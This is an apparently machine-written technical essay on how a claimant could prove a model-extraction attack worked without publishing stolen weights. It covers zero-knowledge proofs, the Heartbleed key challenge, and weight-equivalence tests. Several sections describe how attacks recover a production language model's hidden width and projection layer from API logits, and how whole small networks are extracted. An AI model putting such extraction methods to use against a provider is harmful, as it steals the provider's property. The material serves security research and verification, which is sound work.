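# Proving that a model-extraction attack succeeded without releasing the stolen weights

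## What is being proved, to whom, and why it is difficult

Model extraction is the recovery of a machine-learning model's weights, or of an equivalent copy of the model, by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it computes. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an API, a public interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviews more than 100 papers on these attacks and the defences against them. Some of the attacks try to recover training settings, architecture or learned weights, while others only try to imitate the model's behaviour.

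Suppose someone extracts the weights of a commercial model and wants to convince others that the attack worked. Publishing the weights would prove it, because anyone could load them and compare the answers with those of the company's model. But it would also give rivals and attackers the model for free, and the release couldn't be undone once others had copied the file. Withholding the weights avoids this harm but leaves only a claim that someone who had never extracted the model could also make.

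Security researchers face a milder form of this problem when they disclose software flaws. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes an analyst who finds a flaw in critical software. Telling everyone puts users at risk, while telling only the vendor lets the vendor ignore it. The problem is milder because the details are mostly harmless once the vendor patches the flaw, whereas stolen weights stay sensitive for as long as the model has any value.

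### The parties and the thing taken

The claimant is the person or team that says it has extracted weights. The provider is the company that owns and serves the model. The verifier is whoever the claimant has to convince, which can be the provider, an examiner both sides accept, or the public.

The difficulty of the proof depends on who must be convinced. A provider holds the true weights and can compare them with the extracted ones, but it may prefer to say nothing or to deny an embarrassing theft. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes a similar problem with ordinary bugs, where software makers often ignore outsiders' reports or delay the fix. The public has no such motive, but it sees only what the API returns. An examiner sees whatever the parties agree to show.

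Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, list similar parties for the governance of machine learning (a model owner, an adversary and a trusted arbitrator) and argue that trust begins with unforgeable ownership claims. Their owner wants to prove ownership of a model, whereas a claimant must prove possession of a model that belongs to someone else.

As for the thing taken, a language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, split that computation in two. Everything before the last layer turns a prompt p into a vector g(p) of h numbers. A final matrix W, the projection layer, turns this vector into logits, one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

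logits = W · g(p)

A standard function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. W has l rows and h columns, and h, the hidden width, is much smaller than l. Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. This gap makes extraction possible. A logit vector has l entries, but every logit vector the model can produce lies in the h-dimensional space spanned by the columns of W. An attacker who collects enough of these vectors can work out the dimension of that space, and then the space itself.

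### What a stolen key has that stolen weights lack

Someone who steals an RSA private key can prove they have it without revealing it, using a method cryptographers worked out long ago. An RSA key pair, of the kind that secures many websites, starts from two secret primes, p and q. The public key contains their product n and an exponent e. The private key contains n and a second exponent d, which anyone who knows p or q can work out. Ignoring padding, the holder of the private key signs a message m by computing s = m^d mod n, and anyone can check the signature by confirming that s^e mod n equals m. Nobody knows a practical way to produce s without the private key, and s does not reveal the key. The thief can therefore prove possession by signing a message the doubter picks.

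This happened in public in April 2014 with Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The bug let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, tried to use it to get a private key out of its own test server and failed. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) suggested that the theft might be impossible on servers like Cloudflare's, and invited anyone to attack a deliberately vulnerable one. Roughly nine hours later, the company learned that the key could be stolen. According to Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*, the software engineer Fedor Indutny got the key after at least 2.5 million requests, and Ilkka Mattila of the Finnish cyber security centre NCSC-FI needed only about 100,000. Cloudflare received 8,000 submissions over five days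 and eventually listed 14 winners.

Outsiders could check this themselves without seeing the private key. The blog post *So... The Heartbleed Challenge has been completed* explained how readers could set their own computers to connect to Indutny's machine under the challenge site's name, then visit the site. A browser accepts a machine under that name only if the machine can use the private key that matches the site's certificate. Errata Security's *cloudflare challenge writeup* (2014) instead provides a signature of the message "@ErrataRob got your key", with the commands any reader could use to check it against the site's public certificate.

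The public key also let contestants check whether they had succeeded without asking Cloudflare. Some took each chunk of leaked memory that had the right length, read it as a number and tried dividing n by it. If it divided evenly, the chunk was a prime factor of n, which gave them the private key.

A signature doesn't show how the signer got the key. A key bought from an employee signs just as well as one leaked through Heartbleed, which is presumably why Cloudflare separately confirmed, as Sullivan reports, that the early winners had used only the Heartbleed exploit. Similarly, evidence that someone holds a model's weights may not show that they got them by querying the API.

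Model providers do not routinely publish a number that lets outsiders check a claimed copy of the weights, as the public modulus n lets anyone check the secret primes p and q. Extracted weights are also harder to judge than a private key, which is either right or wrong. They contain numerical error and are in an unknown coordinate system, so someone first has to decide how close is close enough. Recovering from the theft is harder too. Cloudflare revoked and reissued every certificate it managed, but a provider that wants new weights has to train or retrain a model.

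### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Signatures are a special case of a more general method that also works for secrets with no key pair. The method starts with a commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. The committing party joins the data to a long random string and publishes a short fingerprint of the two. A good commitment is hiding, meaning readers can learn nothing about the data from the fingerprint, and binding, meaning the committing party cannot later open it to reveal different data. Without the random string, anyone could uncover easily guessed data, such as a hidden width, by fingerprinting 2,048, then 4,096, and so on until one matched. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes using commitments in bug bounties, in which an organiser plants a bug in a program and publishes a commitment to it before the search begins.

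A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. Suppose a prover claims to know how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every country. The verifier picks one border. The prover opens the commitments for the two countries on either side of it, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. They repeat this with a new shuffle each round.

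Cryptographers ask for four properties, and the map shows each of them:

- Completeness: a prover with a valid colouring passes every round.
- Soundness: if the map has no valid colouring, at least one border is bad in every round, and binding stops the prover from changing a colour after hearing the question. With 20 borders a cheat survives one round with probability at most 19/20, and 300 rounds with a probability of about one in five million.
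- Zero knowledge: the verifier only ever sees two different colours, chosen at random by the shuffle, which he could have made up at home. Hiding protects the rest.
- Proof of knowledge: the prover actually has a colouring, which is more than the bare fact that one exists. The formal test is a thought experiment. If an outsider could rewind the prover to the moment after the commitments and ask about every border in turn, he could read the whole colouring off the answers.

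The hidden colouring is the witness, the data that a prover must hold to make the proof. The last property on the list is the essential one for a claimant. Everybody already agrees that a commercial model's weights exist, so proving this would be worthless, and the claimant must instead prove that they have the weights.

The method extends beyond maps. Cuéllar and colleagues note that such protocols exist for every problem in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which includes comparing two matrices. In practice, the prover writes the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, and shows that some hidden input makes the circuit produce the stated output. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that a verifier can check the resulting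 proof in milliseconds even when the computation took hours.

A proof system that is sound on paper can still accept forged proofs if its code has bugs. In March 2026 a Google team reported more efficient quantum circuits for breaking elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the team withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof in their place. Craig Gidney, who worked on the paper, describes this as a compromise that would give defenders what they needed for planning without giving attackers anything to build on. About two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits announced, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a proof of its own that beat Google's on every metric. It did this by exploiting bugs in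 Google's prover code, not through a quantum breakthrough. Google patched the code, and its scientific claims survived, but for those two weeks a verifier who accepted any proof that passed the check could have accepted a forged one.

### A known program and a secret target

Researchers can already prove in zero knowledge that a software exploit works, but this does not by itself solve the claimant's problem. DARPA reported in 2021 that a team led by Galois had convinced another party, in about eight minutes, that a graphics tool for the Game Boy Advance contained a memory flaw. Trail of Bits, working in the same programme, proved that it could open a smart lock without disclosing how. Its proof statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes and took between 23 and 256 seconds to verify on a desktop PC. Cuéllar and colleagues later did the same for Heartbleed, using an old version of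 OpenSSL.

All of these proofs have the form "I know an input x that makes program P misbehave", where x is hidden and P is public. The verifier has the same P as the prover and knows it is the real one. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) makes this explicit for attacks on blockchain programs. The proof applies the live chain's execution rules, so it guarantees that replaying the hidden attack there would work. Google's case also fits, because the secret circuits perform an elliptic-curve arithmetic operation that any textbook defines.

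A claimant wants to prove "I know a matrix W′ that is close to W", but the verifier does not have W unless the verifier is the provider. This is difficult because a zero-knowledge proof can only tie a witness, here W′, to something public, and W, the obvious choice, is secret.

A prover can keep a system secret and still prove something about it. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a hidden software system obeys a public specification while the system stays behind a commitment. But the prover there has the system, whereas a claimant has only W′ and cannot compute with the provider's W. The claimant can commit to W′, which fixes what they held on a given date, but the commitment alone proves nothing about the model because a commitment to random numbers looks the same.

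### How much the claimant is claiming

How hard all this is depends on the size of the claim, and "we extracted the model" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is "I know a fact about the model", typically its hidden width. This is a single number and can often be guessed. The LLaMA family uses 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192, so someone who knew that list and picked at random would be right about a given model one time in four. A correct width is therefore weak evidence that any extraction took place. Stating the number also discloses it, so a claimant who wants to keep it secret can do little more than commit to it and wait.

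"I hold a layer" is a much stronger claim. For the smallest LLaMA model, W has about 131 million entries, too many to guess. But they make up only around 2% of the model's seven billion weights, and W cannot answer prompts without the rest of the network. The 2024 extraction of the last layer of OpenAI models, the main real case, is a claim of this strength, and it rests on OpenAI's private confirmation.

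The strongest claim, "I hold a working copy", is also the most ambiguous. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy, meaning that the copy performs as well as the original on some kind of task, from fidelity, meaning that it gives approximately the same output on every valid input. Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate another's outputs, can achieve accuracy without recovering any of the original weights. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the new model as typically smaller than the original, so even its hidden width may differ. A verifier who looks only at behaviour must therefore judge whether the copy matches the original more closely than a well-distilled model could. High-fidelity copies of large models were not feasible when Carlini and colleagues wrote, as none of the earlier methods they reviewed scaled to production language models.

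Each larger claim implies the smaller ones. Someone with a copy of the model that reproduces the logits exactly can work out the projection layer's column space, and someone with the layer can count its columns to find the width. But no one can recover the layer from the width alone, or the model from the layer alone, so evidence for a smaller claim should not be accepted as evidence for a larger one.

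Whatever the claim, something has to stand in for the missing public key, and the choice decides whom the verifier has to trust.

| Kind of evidence | What links the claim to the real model | Whom or what the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test on models whose weights the examiner already knows | Nothing direct; the method works elsewhere | The claimant, to have run the same method on the secret model, and the likeness between the two models |
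| Confirmation by the provider | The provider's own comparison | The provider's honesty and care |
| Confirmation by an examiner | A comparison with weights that the provider supplies | The examiner, and the provider to hand over the right weights |
| Check against public outputs | Answers that anyone can get from the API | The provider, to serve the model it names, and the test's power to tell a thief from an imitator |
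| Zero-knowledge proof against committed weights | The provider's published commitment | The provider, to have committed to the weights it really serves, plus the cryptography and its code |
| Zero-knowledge proof that a hidden copy behaves like the original | A set of the original's recorded outputs | The source of those outputs and the choice of prompts, plus the cryptography and its code |

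## When two sets of weights count as the same

A verifier cannot require a claimant's weights to match the provider's exactly. Every honest claimant would fail that test, because a model's outputs do not contain enough information to determine its exact weights.

### Why outputs leave the weights undetermined

Two language models with different weights can be indistinguishable to anyone who sees only their logits. For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden width of one, and a projection layer W equal to the column (2, 4, 6). If the rest of the network produces g(p) = 3 for some prompt p, the logits are (6, 12, 18). A second model whose W is (1, 2, 3) and whose g(p) is always twice as large gives the same logits on every prompt.

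At larger widths a matrix plays the part of the factor of two. Let S be any invertible h × h matrix, meaning that another matrix, S⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

W · g(p) = (W · S) · (S⁻¹ · g(p))

so replacing W by W · S and g by S⁻¹ · g changes no output. The column space stays the same as well, since the columns of W · S are mixtures of the columns of W.

Lemma 4.2 of Carlini and colleagues has two parts. One is that their attack recovers W · S for some unknown S. The logit vectors for many prompts form the columns of a matrix Q. Each is W times a hidden vector, so Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. Singular value decomposition factors Q into a tall matrix with h columns and a wide one with h rows. If the prompts vary enough for the hidden vectors to span all h dimensions, the tall matrix has the same column space as W, so it equals W · S for some S.

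The other part is that nobody can extract W exactly from the logits of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The equation above isn't enough to prove this, because a network of the same architecture must also be able to compute S⁻¹ · g. A transformer keeps a running vector of h numbers for each token. Each block of the network reads this vector through one weight matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another. Suppose someone multiplies the starting vectors and every writing matrix by S⁻¹, and every reading matrix by S. The running vector is now S⁻¹ times what it was, but the reading matrices cancel the change, so each block computes what it did before. The last layer, now W · S, also cancels the change, so the two networks have identical outputs despite their different weights.

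If a claimant produced W entry for entry, in the provider's own coordinates, that would suggest a copied file rather than an extraction. Carlini and colleagues mention one possible exception. Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, so of the infinitely many matrices W · S, only one should consist entirely of permitted values. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance, though particular instances may be easier.

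### How normalisation narrows the freedom

The argument so far leaves out normalisation layers, which nearly all language models with published architectures use. Before the running vector enters a block, one common type, RMSNorm, rescales it to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average of the coordinates.

Most choices of S no longer work once these layers are present. Suppose S⁻¹ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. The vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), which normalisation shrinks by half, while (0, 1) stays as it was and normalisation leaves it alone. The shrinkage depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can cancel it. A rotation avoids this problem because it never changes a vector's length. Rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating, and the next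 reading matrix can absorb the learned scales. ("Rotation" here includes mirror images; the technical term is an orthogonal matrix.)

*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, also relies on the fact that rotating the whole running vector of an RMSNorm transformer, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the transformer's function unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this fact to align the weights of separate transformers. LayerNorm permits slightly fewer rotations because it subtracts the average, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A permitted rotation must keep that direction in place or reverse it.

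For a width of 1,024, this leaves the following freedom, if the last normalisation layer's scales count as part of W:

| Normalisation | Permitted S | Free numbers in S |
|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix | 1,048,576 |
| RMSNorm | any rotation | 523,776 |
| LayerNorm | any rotation that keeps or reverses (1, 1, …, 1) | 522,753 |

In principle, a claimant could recover W up to a rotation. Normalised hidden vectors all lie on a sphere, W maps the sphere to an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid's shape determines W except for a rotation. Carlini and colleagues did this on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. But the computing time grows with up to the sixth power of the width, which means around 10¹⁸ steps at a width of 1,024, and they call the method prohibitive for large production models. Their practical attack does not determine S. A fair test should therefore accept any invertible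 S, which means checking only whether the claimant has the right column space.

### Measuring the distance that remains

Let W′ be the claimant's matrix. A verifier who holds W looks for the h × h matrix G that brings W′ · G as close to W as possible, and measures what is left over:

RMS error = √( average over all entries of (W − W′ · G)² )

Finding G is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to scattered points. Each column of G has h unknowns and must satisfy l equations as closely as possible. Because l is much larger than h, G can't be adjusted to fit just any weights the claimant presents.

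In the toy model, a claimant who submits (1, 2, 3) gets G = 2 and an error of zero. A claimant who submits (1, 0, 0) also gets G = 2, but W′ · G is then (2, 0, 0), which has zeros where W has 4 and 6. The error is 4.16, nearly as large as the typical size of W's entries, 4.32.

W′ · G can be any matrix whose columns lie in the column space of W′. The best choice is the orthogonal projection of W onto that space, and the error is what remains of W after subtracting the projection. The error is zero only if the two column spaces coincide. The RMS error is thus a weighted distance between column spaces. If W is very small in some direction, getting that direction wrong barely increases a claimant's error.

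A few details of the test can change the verdict:

- The raw error depends on the scale of W. An error of 0.0005 is excellent if W's entries are typically around 0.02 and worthless if they are around 0.0005. Dividing the error by the RMS size of W gives a relative error between 0 and 1. It can't exceed 1, because setting G to zero already achieves that.
- W′ must have exactly h columns. Each extra column makes the fit easier, and a claimant who could submit l independent columns of random numbers would get an error of zero.
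- Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits at once, so a claimant who worked from probabilities knows each logit vector only up to such a constant. The verifier should shift every column of both matrices to average zero before comparing them, or a correct extraction may appear to contain an error.

### What a lucky guess would score

OpenAI's ada model has a hidden width of 1,024. It belongs to the GPT-3 family, whose architecture, according to Carlini and colleagues, comes almost entirely from GPT-2. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If ada uses the same vocabulary, its W has 50,257 × 1,024 = 51,463,168 entries. During alignment, the verifier can freely choose the 1,048,576 entries of G, which is about 2% of the number in W, so the claimant has to supply the other 98%.

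Suppose the claimant submits random numbers. Their columns span a random 1,024-dimensional slice of a 50,257-dimensional space. On average such a slice captures a share h/l of the squared length of any vector, because it covers h of the l perpendicular directions. What it misses is 1 − h/l, and since RMS error is a square root, the expected relative error is about

√(1 − h/l) = √(1 − 1,024/50,257) ≈ 0.99

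A random guess therefore misses W by 99% of its size, even after the best possible alignment. The aligned guess captures only 2.04% of the squared length of a single column of W, give or take 0.09 percentage points. The chance that a random guess brings even one column's error down to half that column's length is below one in 10^13,000.

Carlini and colleagues report a baseline of this kind, an RMS of 2 · 10⁻² between a randomly initialised model and the actual weights. This matches the formula's prediction for a layer whose entries are typically about 0.02 in size. Their measured errors on open models and on OpenAI's are well below this baseline.

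A random matrix is easy to beat, however, and a sceptic will more likely suspect that the claimant took the matrix from a public model. If the provider built its product by further training an open model, anyone could download a matrix close to W without extracting anything. Even unrelated models with the same vocabulary may share some of their column space, since both have learned to give similar words similar scores. The verifier should therefore also align the obvious public candidates to W and check whether the claimant's matrix fits much better.

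*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats a related question more formally, testing whether two models were trained from independent random initialisations. Under some assumptions about architecture and training, its tests give exact p-values, the probability of seeing at least as much similarity if the models were independent. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open models, the tests identified every non-independent pair. Such a test could show that a claimed copy is related to the provider's model, but it needs both sets of weights.

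### Agreement on outputs

Aligning a whole network is much harder than aligning its last layer. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) list several changes that don't affect the behaviour of a simple network that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One can multiply everything going into a neuron by a positive number c and divide everything coming out by c, reorder the neurons in a layer, or add neurons that never contribute. *GradMetaNet* (2025) notes that in a transformer one can also multiply an attention head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in its key matrix. By 2026, researchers had also attacked small models with other architectures. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites attacks on convolutional networks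 and on softmax attention. The harmless changes differ between architectures, so a verifier who compares weights has to know which ones apply.

Comparing outputs avoids this. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish functional equivalence from fidelity. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. For fidelity, the copy only has to match the original's top answer as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution.

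Fidelity and accuracy differ on inputs the original gets wrong, because a faithful copy repeats the mistake instead of correcting it. These inputs are therefore the most informative for a verifier. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of inputs, because both are usually right. Imitation also seems to have a fidelity limit. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that, in experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, an imitator with the full training data and all the training settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity because of randomness in training. Directly recovering the weights of a small two-layer network gave 100% agreement on the test samples. In that setting, 99% agreement would have been good evidence against imitation, but the limit may be different for a language model.

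Exact equality is too strict for computers that round their numbers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, use a definition with two tolerances. Models f and f′ are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for an input x drawn from that set,

Pr[ |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is how far apart the two models' outputs may be on the same input, and δ is the share of inputs on which they may be further apart than that. Perfect equivalence is (0, 0).

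The choice of δ matters a lot. The same paper gives results for an earlier attack, by Rolnick and Körding, on a network with 210 parameters. The copy stayed within about 0.0008 of the original on all but a billionth of inputs, but the worst-case figure was about 0.09, over a hundred times larger. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov measured the first number by running about a billion inputs through both networks, which took less than an hour because the networks were tiny. A verifier can't do the same with a commercial API, and a smaller δ requires more test inputs. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts alone.

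### Why nobody can check equivalence in general

Jagielski and colleagues prove two limits on what any verifier can do. The first applies to a verifier who can only query the model. They construct small networks that output zero everywhere except inside one tiny box, whose position depends on k of the input's coordinates. If each coordinate can take p values, the box has pᵏ possible positions, and each query that returns zero rules out only one. For 8-bit images p is 256, so with k = 10 a network only 30 neurons wide can take about 10²⁴ queries to identify. A fake copy that always outputs zero would pass practically any test. A commercial model with a hidden trigger phrase raises the same problem, because a copy without the trigger is not equivalent, yet random prompts would almost never reveal the difference.

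Testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights available. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 11 and the target 8. One network always outputs zero. The other receives a 0 or 1 for each number, adds up the numbers marked 1, and uses three ReLU neurons to output something other than zero only when the sum is 8. The networks differ on the input (1, 1, 0), since 3 + 5 = 8. With a target of 9 they would be equivalent, because no selection of the numbers adds up to 9. A fast general test for equivalence would therefore make it possible to solve every subset-sum problem fast, which nobody knows how to do.

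These are worst cases involving deliberately awkward networks. For ordinary small networks, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov could often prove an upper bound on the error by matching up the neurons, rescaling them, and working out layer by layer how much the remaining differences could affect the output. They also used an exact optimisation method, but the computation it needs grows exponentially, which limits it to small networks. So even a fully cooperative provider with both models on its own machines can certify only that the models agree on the inputs it tried, plus any error bound it can prove from the weights.

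### Close weights and close behaviour

It is tempting to treat similar weights and similar outputs as two measurements of the same thing. Neither implies the other.

Weights that are close to the originals can still behave differently. RMS error averages over every entry, so it can hide a large local fault. If W′ is perfect except that the row for one token is all zeros, and the rows of W have similar lengths, the relative error is about √(1/50,257), or 0.4%, yet the copy cannot score that token properly on any prompt. Errors can also grow as they pass through a deep network. If each layer can double a vector's length, thirty layers can multiply an early error by about a billion. Foerster and colleagues found that, in an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons each, leaving the sign of a single second-layer neuron flipped was enough to lower test accuracy.

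*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a broad family of models and under certain conditions, two models with exactly equal output distributions have internal vectors that match up to an invertible linear map, which is the freedom S from before. *All or None* (2024) gives a counterexample that shows why the conditions are needed. It has three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the hidden vector adds the same amount to all three logits, and softmax cancels it, so that coordinate can take any value without changing the probabilities.

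Nearly identical outputs do not guarantee similar internals either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output distributions are almost the same, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose internal vectors are very different. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found a similar problem in practice. Some of their extracted networks agreed with the original to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of inputs, yet their procedure for aligning the weights still failed. They suspect that these networks have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling.

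Near-perfect agreement on outputs therefore supports a claimant's statement that they hold a working copy, but it does not show that the copy contains the provider's weights, even up to symmetry.

### Why the right width proves little

The hidden width needs no alignment, because no choice of S changes it. A claimed width is either right or wrong, so it is the easiest claim to check, but it is also the easiest to guess. Every true width that Carlini and colleagues publish, from 768 for GPT-2 Small to 8,192 for the largest LLaMA, is a multiple of 64. There are only 256 multiples of 64 up to 16,384, and developers favour a few of them. An outsider can narrow the list further because width tends to rise with a model's total size, which people have tried to estimate for commercial models from their benchmark scores.

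Suppose a verifier gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, and thinks that someone who had extracted nothing would guess the width correctly one time in four. A correct answer then raises the chance to only about 4%. Naming the widths of several models helps less than it seems to, because the guesses are not independent. Anyone who knows the four LLaMA widths and the models' order by size gets all four right.

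A claimant who commits to the number in advance can still cheat, even with the random string that stops outsiders from trying all 256 candidates. The claimant could publish 256 commitments under different names, one for each candidate, and later open only the correct one. The verifier therefore has to know that the claimant made only one commitment.

A claimant can report the wrong width without lying. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence in which the provider adds extra columns to W and feeds them random noise too weak to affect the answers noticeably. They used it to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. A claimant who honestly attacked such a model would report 1,024, and the provider could truthfully reply that the model it trained has a different width.

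## Tests on models whose weights the examiner already knows

A claimant can run the attack on a model whose weights are public, so that an examiner can measure exactly how much the attack recovers. Carlini and colleagues did this with six open language models: two each from OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA, and Pythia, a family built for research.

### Six open language models

The attack finds the width by counting the independent directions in a large collection of logit vectors. Rounding adds many weak extra directions, so the attack ranks the directions by strength and takes the width to be the number before the steepest drop. The RMS errors below were measured after alignment.

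| Model | True width | Extracted width | RMS error of W | Random baseline divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 · 10⁻⁴ | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 · 10⁻⁴ | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 · 10⁻⁵ | 667 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 · 10⁻⁵ | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 · 10⁻⁵ | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 · 10⁻⁵ | 400 |

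The last column divides the random baseline of 2 · 10⁻² by each error. Carlini and colleagues describe this baseline as over 100–500 times their error. The ratios for the two GPT-2 models are only 50 and 33, though luck can't explain even these results or any of the other four. Since a random matrix recovers almost nothing of W, one divided by the ratio is roughly the relative error, which is about 3% for GPT-2 XL and 0.15% for Pythia-1.4B. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives one baseline for all six models, and the typical size of W's entries may vary between them.

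Five of the six measured widths are within one of the true value. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 64 would correct all six, including the sixth, which would change from 757 to 768. A claimant facing a secret model would be sensible to round, but rounding relies on common knowledge about how developers choose widths, so an examiner should ask for the unrounded measurements.

In these tests the attack had access to every logit. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned them all, so against a commercial model they had to reconstruct the logits from more limited responses. They compared the logits reconstructed by several methods with the true ones. The best method agreed to 23 bits on average, about seven decimal digits, and the worst to 6.1 bits, less than two digits. A good score with full logits is therefore a poor guide to how an attack would do through a more restricted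 API, and an examiner should test logit reconstruction and weight extraction together.

Known models also let an examiner look for false positives. Carlini and colleagues had a method for telling from the logits whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and it gave the right answer for GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. But all the open models they knew of with RMSNorm also lacked bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), so the method might have been detecting biases instead. They then tested it on Gopher-7B, which has both RMSNorm and biases, and it still gave the right answer. This check required knowing only Gopher's architecture, which is public, although its weights are not.

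### When the outputs and the stored weights disagree

The attack measured GPT-2 Small's effective width, the number of directions that detectably affect the outputs. It found 757, while the nominal width, the number of columns in the stored matrix, is 768. Carlini and colleagues recorded the model's final hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that they also used only 757 directions. When they ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. At lower precision, rounding had hidden them.

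They could work this out because they had the model. If the model had been secret, an honest claimant would have reported 757 and an honest provider would have answered 768. An examiner can avoid this dispute by asking the provider for both numbers.

A provider can also make the effective width larger than the true width. The decoy defence made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding 256 columns to W that carry only noise. These columns are perpendicular to the real ones and large enough to look like part of a real layer.

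The decoy makes it unclear which matrix counts as "the weights". A successful attack on the altered model would return 1,024 columns that span the real column space plus 256 meaningless directions. If the provider aligned this result with its original 768-column matrix, the fit would be excellent because all the real directions are present. The extra columns would barely improve the fit, since 256 random directions capture only about 0.5% of the squared length of a typical vector with 50,257 entries. But a verifier who insisted on 768 columns would reject the claim. Comparing the result with the matrix that the API runs avoids this problem.

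The attack remains a valid measurement of outputs despite GPT-2 Small's missing directions and the decoy. Both cases show that conclusions about what is stored can be wrong when they are drawn from outputs, whether by accident, as with GPT-2 Small, or by design, as with the decoy. An examiner who sees the attack succeed on an undefended open model still can't tell whether the secret target has a decoy.

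### Whole networks, on a small scale

Researchers have recovered all the layers, not just the projection layer, of much smaller networks, mostly ones that use ReLU. Along any straight line of inputs, a ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces and can bend only where the input to some neuron crosses zero. The location and sharpness of each bend depend on the weights, so outputs can reveal weights deep inside the network, up to the harmless changes described earlier.

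The largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted in 2020 had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. After about three million queries, no weight was off by more than about 1.4 · 10⁻⁹, and no input could make the copy's output differ from the original's by more than about 4 · 10⁻⁸. On the same network, the earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues had left weight errors of up to 0.29. For a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, the largest output error was about 7 · 10⁻¹³. These errors are far smaller than those for the language models above, but the conditions favored the attackers, who knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs, and received complete outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

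Later results on deeper networks are harder to interpret because some tests gave the attack part of the answer. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. Attacks of this kind find each neuron's weights up to a common factor, then work out whether that factor is positive or negative. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested only the second step and assumed that the rest was already known. When Foerster and colleagues ran the complete attack, the bottleneck was the part skipped in 2024, and finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the time. In 98 minutes, they extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

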